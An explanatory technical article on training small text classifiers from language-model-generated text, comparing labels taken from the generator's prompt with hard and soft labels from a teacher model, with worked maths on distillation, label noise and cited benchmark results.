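# Training small classifiers on language-model-generated text with a teacher's soft predictions

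## Teachers, students and where a training label comes from

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a pair of sentences "same meaning" or "different meaning". Developers usually train one on examples that people have labelled. Where such examples are scarce, a large language model, called the generator, can write more, but each new text still needs a label. The developer can take the label from the prompt, marking a text as positive because the prompt asked for a positive review. Or a stronger classifier, called the teacher, can process the finished text and return a probability for every class. The small classifier being trained, called the student, then learns to match those probabilities.

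A large model can often do the classification itself, so the reason to train a student is mainly cost. In *Efficient Deep Learning*, a survey of ways to make neural networks smaller and faster, Menghani (2021) observes that training may be a one-time expense, while predictions cost money for as long as the service runs. Some classifiers also have to run on a phone or another small device, for privacy or because the connection is unreliable.

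The harder problem is finding text to train on. Unlabelled text is plentiful in general, but He, Nassar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generate, Annotate, and Learn* that text suited to a particular task often is not, especially when each input is a pair of related sentences. Tang, Lu and Lin (2019) ran into this problem in *Natural Language Generation for Effective Knowledge Distillation*. For a film-review task, they could split IMDb reviews into sentences. For two tasks that compare sentences, they found nothing suitable, because the makers of most such datasets have to balance the classes by hand. Two sentences picked at random from a newspaper almost never mean the same thing, so the pairs in a raw collection would almost all belong to one class.

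### Logits, probabilities and losses

Suppose a review reads: "I wanted to love this film, and for twenty minutes I did." A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a teacher's logits are 0 for "positive" and 0.85 for "negative", the exponentials are 1 and about 2.34. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.70, which are the teacher's soft prediction. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so "negative" becomes (0, 1).

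With two classes, a soft prediction adds only a degree of confidence to the hard label, but with three or more it also ranks the wrong answers. If a teacher gives 0.90 to "car", 0.09 to "truck" and 0.01 to "carrot", its prediction contains some information about what cars look like that the hard label "car" leaves out.

Training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the target $p$, usually cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. Suppose the student gives the twenty-minutes review 0.20 for "positive" and 0.80 for "negative". Its cross-entropy is $-\log 0.80$, or 0.22 (with natural logarithms), against the hard label "negative", 1.61 against "positive", and 0.64 against the teacher's soft prediction.

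That last figure would be 0.61 even for a student that matched the teacher exactly, because of the teacher's own uncertainty. Subtracting 0.61 leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here 0.03, which is zero when the two distributions coincide. The amount subtracted depends only on the teacher, so, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), the two measures differ by a constant, and minimising either one trains the same student.

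### Distillation, and why fresh inputs help

Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The idea is older than fluent language models. By Menghani's account, Bucilă and colleagues used large ensembles (groups of models with pooled predictions) to label synthetic data, and found that a single network a thousand times smaller could mimic them. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). In its basic recipe, a developer trains the teacher and records its soft predictions on a collection of inputs called the transfer set, which needs no human labels. The developer then trains the student to minimise its cross-entropy with those predictions. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the predictions with a setting called temperature.

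Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft predictions. This comparison slightly favors distillation, because the small network had no other safeguard against overfitting in the first run. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised the constant that the network adds to the logit for 3. The student's only information about 3s was the small probability that the teacher had given to "3" on images of other digits.

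For these digits, the transfer set was the teacher's own training set, and Hinton and colleagues reported that such reuse works well. However, a powerful teacher may fit its training examples perfectly, in which case its predictions on them add little to the labels. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) contains a proof for an extreme case, in which the teacher's probabilities on new inputs approach the true ones as data accumulate, but its predictions on the training inputs exactly match their labels. A student that sees the teacher's output only on those training inputs gets no information beyond the labels.

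Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the effect on images. Their teachers classified all of their training data correctly but noticeably less of the test data, so the logits used to train a student on that same training data differed from those it would need on new data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one student scored 66.2% without distillation and 71.5% when distilled on the teacher's training set. Adding synthetic images from a generator raised its score to 76.7%, close to the teacher's 78.1%. The synthetic images helped better students less. For example, they added 0.7 points over distillation on the training set for a student that scored 94.2% without distillation.

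Liu and colleagues also offer a reason why synthetic inputs suit distillation in particular. Ordinary training tries to learn the true relation between inputs and classes, and a new synthetic input comes with no new observation of that relation. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher, whose exact output is available for any input. Their results fit this explanation, since the same mixtures of real and synthetic images that helped the distilled student made an ordinarily trained one worse. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) adds that a student with a large, freshly labelled transfer set overfits less simply because it has more data.

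Tang and colleagues also needed more inputs than the original training sentences to distill a useful small network for text. Distillation on those sentences alone raised the network's score on film reviews only from 87.6% to 88.4%, and lowered its score on a grammaticality task from 9.5 to 0, the level of uninformed guessing.

Fresh inputs are not always better than the teacher's training inputs. In an image experiment by Stanton and colleagues, students distilled on new data chose the same class as the teacher more often than students distilled on the teacher's training data, but were less accurate. Using both sets gave the best result. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies simple, mathematically tractable models. In these models, a student trained only on a teacher's predictions for fresh inputs can beat the teacher, but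 it can also do substantially worse. Combining the two models' predictions improves the results, but even then, more unlabelled inputs need not reduce the error.

### Three pipelines for a film-review classifier

A developer who wants a film-review classifier and has a generator to hand can build the training set in at least three ways.

Pipeline A takes the label from the prompt. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroGen*, did this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They picked a class at random and named it in the prompt. For the positive class, they gave GPT-2 the opening "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by a quotation mark, let it write until it closed the quotation, and added the text to the training set as "positive". The class named in the prompt is called the conditioning label. With 200,000 such reviews, a student of 66 million parameters reached 87.3%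 on a standard film-review test, against 89.7% for the same network trained on human labels. The method did less well on sentence pairs, reaching 71.2% against 88.1% on a question-answering task. For pairs, Ye and colleagues took the first text from an existing unlabelled corpus and had GPT-2 write only the second, though they note that a generator could write the first text too.

In pipeline B the generator writes a review, the teacher classifies it, and the teacher's most probable class becomes a hard label. Pipeline C is the same except that the student trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities.

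Suppose the generator, when prompted for a positive review, produced the one about the twenty minutes. The teacher assigns "positive" a probability of 0.30, and the student currently assigns it 0.20. The difference between the student's probability and the target determines the direction and size of this example's effect on the student's logit for "positive".

| Pipeline | Source of the label | Kind of label | Target (positive, negative) | Push on the "positive" logit |
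|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generator's prompt | Hard | (1, 0) | Up, 0.80 |
| B | Teacher | Hard | (0, 1) | Down, 0.20 |
| C | Teacher | Soft | (0.30, 0.70) | Up, 0.10 |

A and B both use hard labels but from different labellers, and here the labels contradict each other. Going from B to C changes only the softness of the label. The hard label in B raises the student's probability that the review is negative, while the soft label in C lowers it, because the student's probability is already higher than the teacher's. An experiment that compares A directly with C changes both the labeller and the softness of the label, so it cannot show which change mattered.

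Pipelines A and B can be compared fairly only if they use the same texts, which is easy to arrange. The developer generates reviews for requested classes, discards the conditioning labels and has the teacher label the finished texts, a step known as relabelling. *UniGen* (2024), a later method for sentiment classification, includes a form of relabelling because plain generation produces some mislabelled and irrelevant texts. If pipelines B and C use reviews written without a requested class, the mix of classes also changes. Tang and colleagues used GPT-2 to write sentence pairs in the style of a paraphrase dataset. The original dataset had 2.07 matching pairs for every non-matching one, while the generated set had 0.41.

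### Two ways to factor the same distribution

Behind the pipelines lie two ways of writing one probability. A labelled example is a draw from a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ over texts $x$ and classes $y$, and

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Pipeline A follows the first product by choosing a class and then writing a text for it. Pipelines B and C follow the second by writing a text and then finding its class. The two routes would produce the same data if every component were perfect, but real generators and teachers have flaws, and the student inherits different flaws from each route.

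He and colleagues work out what pipeline A teaches. Write $g(x \mid y)$ for the generator's probability of producing text $x$ when asked for class $y$. With unlimited data, the student that minimises the cross-entropy assigns

$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{g(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} g(x \mid y')\,P(y')},$$

which is Bayes' rule applied to the generator. If the generator writes the twenty-minutes review three times as often for the "positive" prompt as for the "negative" one, and the developer requests both classes equally, the ideal student gives it 0.75 for "positive". Whether the review is in fact favourable has no bearing on that number. Under pipeline C the ideal student would return the teacher's 0.30, and under B it would return 0, since B keeps only the peak of $P(y \mid x)$. (Drawing each hard label at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, would give the same loss as C on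 average.)

He et al. prefer the second route because classifiers obtained by inverting a generator had been less accurate than classifiers trained directly for the task. This premise is empirical, and they were using GPT-2. The algebra holds for any generator, but how much pipeline A loses depends on how closely the generator's use of "positive" matches the task's definition.

### The benchmark tasks

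Most of the experiments use tasks from GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Five of these tests are relevant here, and each has two classes.

- SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank): is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? It has 67,000 training examples.
- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment): does one sentence follow from another? There are only 2,500 training pairs, based on news and Wikipedia text.
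- MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus): do two sentences from online news mean the same thing? In 68% of the pairs they do, and there are 3,700 pairs for training.
- CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability): is a string of words a grammatical English sentence? The 8,500 training examples come from books and articles on linguistic theory.
- QNLI (Question-answering Natural Language Inference): does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a given question? It has 105,000 training pairs.

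These tasks are usually scored by accuracy. MRPC results often also include F1, which combines missed positives and false alarms into one measure. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and papers often multiply it by 100. The tasks are old but still in use. For example, *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of one type of neural network, includes tests on all of them except SST-2.

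In Pipeline A, the generator has to write a different kind of text for each task. For SST-2 it writes a favourable sentence about a film, a kind of text that is common online. For RTE it writes a sentence that a given passage does or does not support, and for CoLA it writes an ungrammatical sentence.

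## Why text generated for a label often fails to match it

In Pipeline A, the generator continues the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The pipeline then labels the finished text with the class named in the prompt, and no later step checks that the text matches that class.

For RTE, the best prompt Ye and colleagues found contained a passage and a statement that the following sentence was definitely correct, or definitely wrong. GPT-2 then wrote that sentence. Ye and colleagues threw out texts that were very short, very long or missing the closing quotation mark. For sentence pairs, they also steered generation away from wording that would suit the other class equally well. But they never checked whether a finished text matched its label before training on it.

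GPT-2 is old, but most synthetic text still comes from prompts that specify what the text should be like, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026).

### Where text and label come apart

The class in the prompt only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens. Suppose the generator is prompted for a positive review and opens with "I wanted to love this film". In ordinary writing, that opening usually leads to a complaint, so a complaint is a likely continuation even though the prompt contains the word "positive".

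GPT-2 was especially prone to such drift because it had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, give examples from film reviews that GPT-2 wrote in the same way. A review that begins "One of the worst cult films ever made" is labelled "positive", and one that praises a film about American troops in Afghanistan is labelled "negative". Increasing the model's size alone did not solve the problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced their 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with the 175-billion-parameter OPT and kept the same prompt, the student's accuracy on QNLI fell from 71.2% to 53.0%. Guessing gives about 50%, so OPT's questions probably had little to do with the requested class.

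RTE and QNLI are harder than film reviews because the label describes a relation between two texts. A sentence that follows from a passage must not add anything to it, so one invented date or name makes the label wrong. In one of Ye and colleagues' published examples, GPT-2 met this condition by copying the passage's first sentence almost word for word. Correct examples of the other class are much easier to generate, since most sentences on a topic do not follow from any given passage. When prompted to write something "definitely wrong" after a passage about which types of Ebola virus affect humans, GPT-2 wrote that the latest documented case was a man from Sierra Leone who died in 2015. The passage does not contradict this, so GPT-2 did not do what the prompt asked, but the label "does not follow" was still correct.

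Some texts have no clear class. Gao and colleagues list a "positive" review as mislabelled because it describes a "long, pompous, chain-smoking movie" that "makes a big hit out of not very much at all". Most readers would take this as an insult, though the last part could pass for grudging admiration. The review about the twenty good minutes is similarly unclear, and either hard label would overstate its clarity.

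The generator can also produce text that doesn't fit the task. When GPT-2 was prompted for a question that a passage about Gaddafi's government did not answer, it produced a garbled one about financing from an "international revolution from Germany (4)". The label is correct, but nobody would ask the question. Gao and colleagues treat off-task text as a separate problem from wrong labels, and found that it made up a small part of the bad examples in their film reviews. But the two problems can be hard to distinguish. One text they call off-task begins "A fresh and visceral portrait of a man" and has the label "negative", so it could just as well be a favourable review with the wrong label.

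### Correctness against diversity

How often the text matches its label depends partly on how the generator picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 0.9.

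Ye and colleagues measured how each method affected correctness and diversity on IMDb film reviews and QNLI. To measure correctness, they trained a RoBERTa-large classifier on the human-labelled data and counted how often it agreed with the label each text was generated for. To measure diversity, they used Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with 999 others from the same set, so lower values mean more varied text.

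| Source of the text | IMDb correctness | IMDb Self-BLEU | QNLI correctness | QNLI Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled data | 92.42% | 0.30 | 92.96% | 0.14 |
| Greedy | 99.67% | 0.92 | 83.18% | 0.54 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 94.46% | 0.59 | 74.03% | 0.28 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 84.91% | 0.25 | 64.31% | 0.14 |
| Top-k, k = 80 | 84.11% | 0.20 | 62.94% | 0.12 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 82.53% | 0.15 | 63.37% | 0.11 |

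Switching from greedy decoding to top-k sampling with k = 40 lowered correctness by about 15 points on IMDb and 19 on QNLI, but made the texts about as varied as the human-labelled ones. Sampling less probable tokens makes text more varied, but also gives the generator more chances to produce text outside the requested class. Even so, the 66-million-parameter student did worse on both tasks when trained on greedy output than on any of the sampled sets.

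The correctness figures need some care, because RoBERTa-large makes mistakes too. It agreed with only 92 to 93% of the labels on the human-labelled data. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy and $t$ the share of conditioning labels that are right. With two classes, the classifier agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the measured agreement is

$$m = ta + (1-t)(1-a).$$

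If the human labels are all correct and the classifier is as accurate on synthetic text as on human text, the 64.31% for QNLI corresponds to a true rate of about 67%, and the 84.91% for IMDb to about 91%. The same calculation gives an impossible 109% for greedy decoding on IMDb, so the classifier must have made fewer mistakes on those reviews than on human ones. The greedy reviews were probably easier to classify because they were repetitive and plain. Their 99.67% therefore does not show that their labels were more reliable than people's.

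Even if the generated text did not depend on the prompt, it would match its label half the time, because the two classes are drawn equally often. The QNLI questions generated with nucleus sampling, or with top-k sampling at k = 40 or 80, match their labels at rates closer to this 50% than to 100%.

Ye and colleagues also had four experts rate 100 IMDb texts for each of three decoding methods, counting a text as correct only if it had the right label and was on topic. Greedy text scored 0.91, nucleus sampling 0.81 and top-k sampling (k = 40) 0.72, against 0.92 for human-written reviews. The classifier also scored greedy text highest, but it scored top-k slightly above nucleus sampling. With 100 texts per method, the nine-point difference between the experts' scores for those two could be due to chance.

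Gao and colleagues repeated the automatic check with the same size of GPT-2 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. Their version of RoBERTa-large agreed with more of the human labels on IMDb, 96.22%, but with only 75.86% of the synthetic ones, almost seven points fewer than in the earlier paper. Agreement with the synthetic labels was much higher for reviews of Amazon products and Yelp businesses, at 93.58% and 94.47%. Film reviews may be harder because they also describe plots. A favourable review of a war film contains many unpleasant words, and a generator can slip from describing unpleasant events to criticising the film.

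Text from newer generators still lacks variety. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) used open models from the Qwen, Llama, Olmo and Gemma families. They often had to generate 3 to 25 times more data to match the size of the human datasets, partly because they removed near-duplicates.

### Judging a finished text

He et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 to write RTE pairs for a requested class, then had a human annotator label 100 randomly chosen pairs. The requested class matched the annotator's label on 72 pairs. Labels from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned as a classifier matched on 86, and those from a RoBERTa classifier matched on 90.

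The GPT-2 classifier's result is the most interesting of the three because both sides of the comparison used GPT-2. The GPT-2 that labelled finished pairs beat the one that wrote pairs for a given label, whereas RoBERTa might have won simply because it is a better model.

Generated text can fail to match its label because the language model chooses each token before the rest of the text exists and cannot revise earlier tokens when a later one breaks the match. If each sentence of a five-sentence review had an independent 5% chance of contradicting the requested class, 23% of reviews would contain at least one such sentence. A classifier reads the whole text before making a single choice between two classes.

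The generator and the classifier also learn from different objectives. A generator fine-tuned on labelled pairs learns to predict every token, and most tokens depend on grammar and topic, not on the class. A classifier's training loss depends only on the class, which is a considerable advantage when there are only about 2,500 training pairs, as in RTE. Even so, the RoBERTa classifier disagreed with the annotator on 10 of the 100 pairs.

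With a sample of only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 63 to 80% for the conditioning labels, 78 to 91% for the GPT-2 classifier and 83 to 94% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa got only four more pairs right than the GPT-2 classifier, so the order of the two is uncertain. Its lead over the conditioning labels is more certain. The evidence for that lead is weakest if RoBERTa and the conditioning labels were never wrong on the same pair. Even then, only RoBERTa would be right on 28 pairs and only the conditioning label on 10, a split that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

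The audit also used only one annotator. Whether one sentence follows from another is often arguable, so without a second opinion there is no way to tell how many of the 28 apparent errors were real. The audit covers only one task and one small generator. It is reasonable evidence that GPT-2's conditioning labels on RTE were worse than a classifier's, but it doesn't show that the 72% would hold for other tasks or models.

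### Audits of current models

With recent models, mismatches seem rare when each text has one label from a short list, but they can still be common when labels are fine-grained or subjective, or when a text has several. The most favourable figure comes from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of small classifiers trained on messages written by a language model. A model from another family agreed with 96.5% of the labels on 1,065 test items. The model that wrote the items had also screened them in a second pass, so this figure doesn't measure how often unscreened text matches its label. Both labels also came from models, and two models can make the same mistake.

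*SynthAVE* (2026) reports the accuracy of synthetic labels on e-commerce data, though the text was not necessarily generated from those labels. Of 12,726 labels, 946 were wrong and 92.6% were correct. Experts judged only the 1,416 cases in which a panel of language models disagreed with the label. The rest were counted as correct, although a separate check put their error rate at 2.37%. Including those errors lowers the overall accuracy by about two points.

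*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) reports much worse results. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 10,000 course reviews for the benchmark. Each prompt named one to three aspects of the course from a list of 20, such as workload, pacing or exam fairness, and gave each a negative, neutral or positive sentiment. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checked 250 of the reviews under instructions to be strict. It found the requested aspect in the text 77% of the time and the requested sentiment only 42% of the time. Only 21% of the reviews matched every requested sentiment.

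An automatic checker that is too strict could exaggerate the problem. Aperstein and Apartsin's audit accepted only 69% of the human labels on real student feedback, though it rejected 89% of those with the sentiment deliberately reversed. But people were no more lenient than the audit when they judged the synthetic reviews. Three annotators labelled 300 of these reviews without knowing which labels the prompts had requested. By majority vote, the requested aspect was present in 70% of cases, and the sentiment matched the requested one in 38%.

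Part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.70 for whether an aspect was present but only 0.49 for its sentiment. If annotators disagree about whether a remark on pacing is neutral or negative, the label given to the generator can't match all of their judgments.

The prompts may have made mismatches more likely. To make the reviews realistic, Aperstein and Apartsin told the model not to go through the aspects like a checklist and to mention some only in passing. They also drew properties such as emotional tone, hedging and contradictions at random, separately from the sentiments. A prompt could therefore call for a negative opinion in a mild, hedged and self-contradicting review. This resembles the trade-off in the GPT-2 experiments, except that the variety comes from the prompt instead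 of the choice of tokens.

Another of their tests suggests that the model alone does not explain the errors. On a separate set of 150 prompts, four generators from different companies produced the requested aspect 92 to 97% of the time and the requested sentiment 76 to 90% of the time, again as judged by GPT-5.2. GPT-5-nano had the lowest sentiment score, but its 76% was still far above the 42% for the large set. The same model can therefore have different rates of label errors, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

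Checking examples during generation can help them match their labels. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares plain prompting of Qwen2.5 with a process that includes verification steps. A separate classifier, trained on human-labelled restaurant reviews, checked 1,800 examples from each method. The examples generated with verification matched their intended labels substantially more often on every task.

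There is also some indirect evidence from fine-grained sentiment and emotion classification. Lago and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic film-review sentences in five sentiment classes and reached 38 to 43% accuracy on human-labelled test data, against 58% with human training data. On tweets that can express several emotions at once, the overlap between predicted and true labels was 26 to 41% with synthetic training data, against 59% with human data. Wrong labels are only one possible cause, since the synthetic texts may also differ from real ones in style and content. But most of the synthetic sets were easier for a classifier to learn than the human ones, so their labels were probably not mostly random. It is more likely that the labels are fairly consistent but the boundaries between classes differ from those the human annotators used. The difference between a positive and a very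 positive review is largely a convention, and a prompt that only names the class does not convey it.

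## How wrong labels damage the classifier trained on them

Suppose people would call a certain kind of review positive 60% of the time. A classifier trained on enough correctly labelled reviews would give such a review a 0.60 probability of being positive, and so classify it as positive. If some of the training labels are wrong, the classifier instead learns how often such reviews are labelled positive in the training data, which may not be 60% of the time.

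### How noise moves the decision boundary

Let $\eta$ be the true probability that a text is positive. Let $a$ be the share of positive texts that carry the label "negative", and $b$ the share of negative texts that carry the label "positive". A text with the label "positive" is either a positive text with the right label or a negative text with the wrong one, so the probability of that label is

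$$\tilde\eta = (1-a)\,\eta + b\,(1-\eta) = (1-a-b)\,\eta + b.$$

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation for a classifier trained on noisy labels. A student that learns $\tilde\eta$ perfectly chooses "positive" when $\tilde\eta$ is above 0.5. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, this happens when

$$\eta > \frac{0.5-b}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.05$, the boundary is 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. The review that people would call positive 60% of the time gets a probability of 0.44, so the student calls it negative. The student makes the same mistake on every text with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.69. A review that everyone would call positive gets 0.70, so the student still labels obvious cases correctly, and the damage depends on how many texts are ambiguous.

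The human audit of 100 RTE pairs by He and colleagues gives a rough idea of realistic error rates. Their published precision and recall for the three labellers fit a single set of human labels only if the two columns are swapped. With the columns swapped, the conditioning label was wrong for 18 of the 53 pairs in one class (34%) and 10 of the 47 in the other (21%). Those rates would put the boundary at 0.64, although with so few pairs the two true rates could be equal. Current generators can make far fewer errors on simple tasks. The most favourable recent audit found 3.5% disagreement, which would move the boundary of a balanced two-class task no further than 0.54, even if all the errors were in one class.

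A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can undo the shift by comparing the student's output with a different threshold, which is 0.375 instead of 0.5 in the first example. According to *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019), a model of the noisy labels and a model of the clean ones make the same decisions once the threshold is right. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues instead change the loss so that its average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct ones. For more than two classes, a matrix of error rates replaces $a$ and $b$, as *Label Noise* (2024) explains. The developer can't determine these rates from the prompts alone and has to estimate them, for example by checking a few hundred texts by hand.

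These corrections also assume that the error rate depends only on the class, which is unlikely for generated text. Suppose GPT-2 so often writes favourable reviews of war films when prompted for negative ones that 60% of the favourable war-film reviews are labelled "negative". The student then learns to classify such reviews as negative, even if only 5% of all labels are wrong, and more text from the same generator would only reinforce the error. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), label noise is harmless exactly when the most probable class for every input is also its most probable label. The best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones.

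### Noise that leaves the boundary in place

If both classes have the same error rate $\tau$, and it is below 0.5, the decision boundary stays at 0.5. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) proves this by showing that $\tilde\eta - 0.5 = (1-2\tau)(\eta - 0.5)$, where $\eta$ and $\tilde\eta$ are the probabilities of the positive class under the true and noisy labels, so $\tilde\eta - 0.5$ has the same sign as $\eta - 0.5$. With more classes, more noise is tolerable if the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes. For example, a text that clearly belongs to one of four classes still gets the right label more often than any other as long as fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong.

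However, symmetric noise makes each label less informative. With $\tau = 0.2$, a text with a 0.60 true probability of being positive is labeled "positive" 56% of the time, so its distance from the 0.5 boundary shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the student needs about 2.8 times as many labels.

Text is easy to generate, so a developer can often supply the extra examples. Gao and colleagues trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network with about 7 million parameters and no pretraining, on film reviews generated by GPT-2. Its accuracy on IMDb rose from 62.4% with 10,000 reviews to 71.5% with 200,000 and 78.3% with a million.

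A student can even be more accurate than its labels. When Ye and colleagues generated QNLI questions with top-k sampling at k = 40, about 67% of the labels were right, by the estimate in the previous section. Their student, the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT, reached 70.4% accuracy on human-labelled questions. Using k = 5 made the labels about ten points more accurate but raised the student's accuracy by only 1.4 points, possibly because the questions were also less varied.

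### Learning the generator's own classifier

In pipeline A, the "noisy" probability comes from applying Bayes' rule to the generator, so the ideal student matches the generator's implicit classifier.

He and colleagues were mainly concerned with synthetic data added to real labelled data, where the same effect is weaker but still present. Write $f_g(y \mid x)$ for the generator's classifier, $g(x)$ for its overall probability of writing $x$, and $\lambda$ for the weight on real data. The ideal student is then an average of the truth and the generator's classifier:

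$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{\lambda P(x)\,P(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)\,f_g(y \mid x)}{\lambda P(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)}.$$

Suppose the true probability that the review about the twenty good minutes is positive is 0.30, but the generator's classifier gives 0.75. If the review is equally common in the real and synthetic data, and both have equal weight in training, the ideal student gives 0.525 and calls the review positive. Without the synthetic data, it would have given 0.30 and called the review negative.

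This pull does harm only if such generative classifiers are less accurate than discriminative ones, which estimate the class directly from the text. To support this premise, He and colleagues cited a 2019 paper by Ravuri and Vinyals, which was about image generators.

*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) recounts an older theoretical comparison by Ng and Jordan of a simple discriminative classifier and a simple generative one. The discriminative classifier tended to have a lower error with unlimited data, but the generative one could get close to its own unlimited-data error with fewer examples.

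Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, using nine text datasets, three model sizes, and training sets from 128 examples up to the full data. One of their generative classifiers works as in He and colleagues' argument, putting each label in front of the text and choosing the one that makes the text most probable. At 12 layers, it beat the discriminative classifier when examples were scarce but lost with the full data. With a single layer, only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data grew. The premise therefore holds for large datasets, but not for large models with little data. Kasa and colleagues trained everything from scratch, so their results may not carry over to pretrained generators.

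Gao and colleagues' results allow a rough check on GPT-2. Their baseline put each class name into the prompt, followed it with the text to classify, and chose the class with the highest probability, which is close to applying Bayes' rule to the generator. It averaged 77.9% over eight tasks, compared with 92.3% for DistilBERT trained on human labels. On SST-2, GPT-2 and DistilBERT were half a point apart, even though GPT-2 had no labelled examples.

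More surprisingly, DistilBERT trained on GPT-2's conditioning labels averaged 83.2%, more than five points above the classifier that is supposed to be its ideal. On news topics, where both methods used the same prompt, it scored 76.5% against 68.8%. This may be partly because sampling only from the more probable tokens changes the generator's distribution. A pretrained student with limited data may also fail to learn some of the generator's quirks. The Bayes argument correctly describes the limit of unlimited data, but a real student can stop well short of that limit and be more accurate as a result.

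The old contrast between generative and discriminative classifiers is less useful for current models. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) identifies a third kind, pseudo-generative, that has become common with pretrained language models. In Kasa and colleagues' version, the label comes after the text, so the model processes the whole text before it predicts the class. After a language model writes text for a requested label, a developer can use the same model in this way to check whether the label fits. Neither Ng and Jordan's theory nor Kasa and colleagues' experiments show how much more accurate the predicted label is than the requested one for a current model.

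### The same text with a different label

He et al. tested their argument with RoBERTa-base, a pretrained classifier. They fine-tuned it on each task's real training data, then added 40 times as much synthetic text from GPT-2. Real and synthetic examples had equal weight in training. In the first version, GPT-2 wrote each text for a requested class, and that class was kept as the label. In the second, a RoBERTa-base model already fine-tuned on the real data relabelled text from the same generator with its soft predictions. The third used text that GPT-2 wrote without a requested class.

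| Synthetic text | Labels | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8 | 78.8 | 90.1 | 63.6 |
| Written for a class | Conditioning | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 58.4 |
| Written for a class | Teacher | 95.4 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Written without a class | Teacher | 95.3 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 65.1 |

Synthetic text with conditioning labels made the classifier worse on all four tasks, even though half the training weight was on correctly labelled data. Text from the same generator helped on all four when the teacher labelled it, so the conditioning labels were the problem. The difference between the two ranges from 2.5 points on SST-2 to 6.8 on CoLA, far more than the variation between training runs. Asking GPT-2 for a particular class made almost no difference once the teacher had relabelled the text.

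The experiment compared hard conditioning labels with soft teacher labels, so it changed both the source of the labels and their softness. Softness cannot explain most of the difference, because hard teacher labels on text written without a class still beat the conditioning labels by 2.1 to 6.3 points. The conditioning labels also came from GPT-2 and the teacher's from RoBERTa, which is generally the better classifier. The experiment therefore shows that this teacher's labels were better than this generator's, but not how much of the advantage came from labelling a finished text.

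It was also an experiment in self-training, where the student is as large as the teacher, so it does not show how a much smaller student would respond. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that wrong labels may harm small networks more when they have no pretraining, since cleaning the data helped their LSTM more than it helped DistilBERT.

In *Tiny models from tiny data*, Landolsi and Kahl (2024) ran a similar comparison with small students, but on images. They had only five real examples of each class and used an image generator to make thousands more. They expected making a representative image of a class to be harder than classifying a finished one. If the generator makes an image of the wrong class, a good teacher labels it according to what it shows. The training set becomes less representative, but the student does not learn a wrong answer. With a strong teacher, relabelling the images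 raised the accuracy of an 8-million-parameter student from 91.9% to 94.1%.

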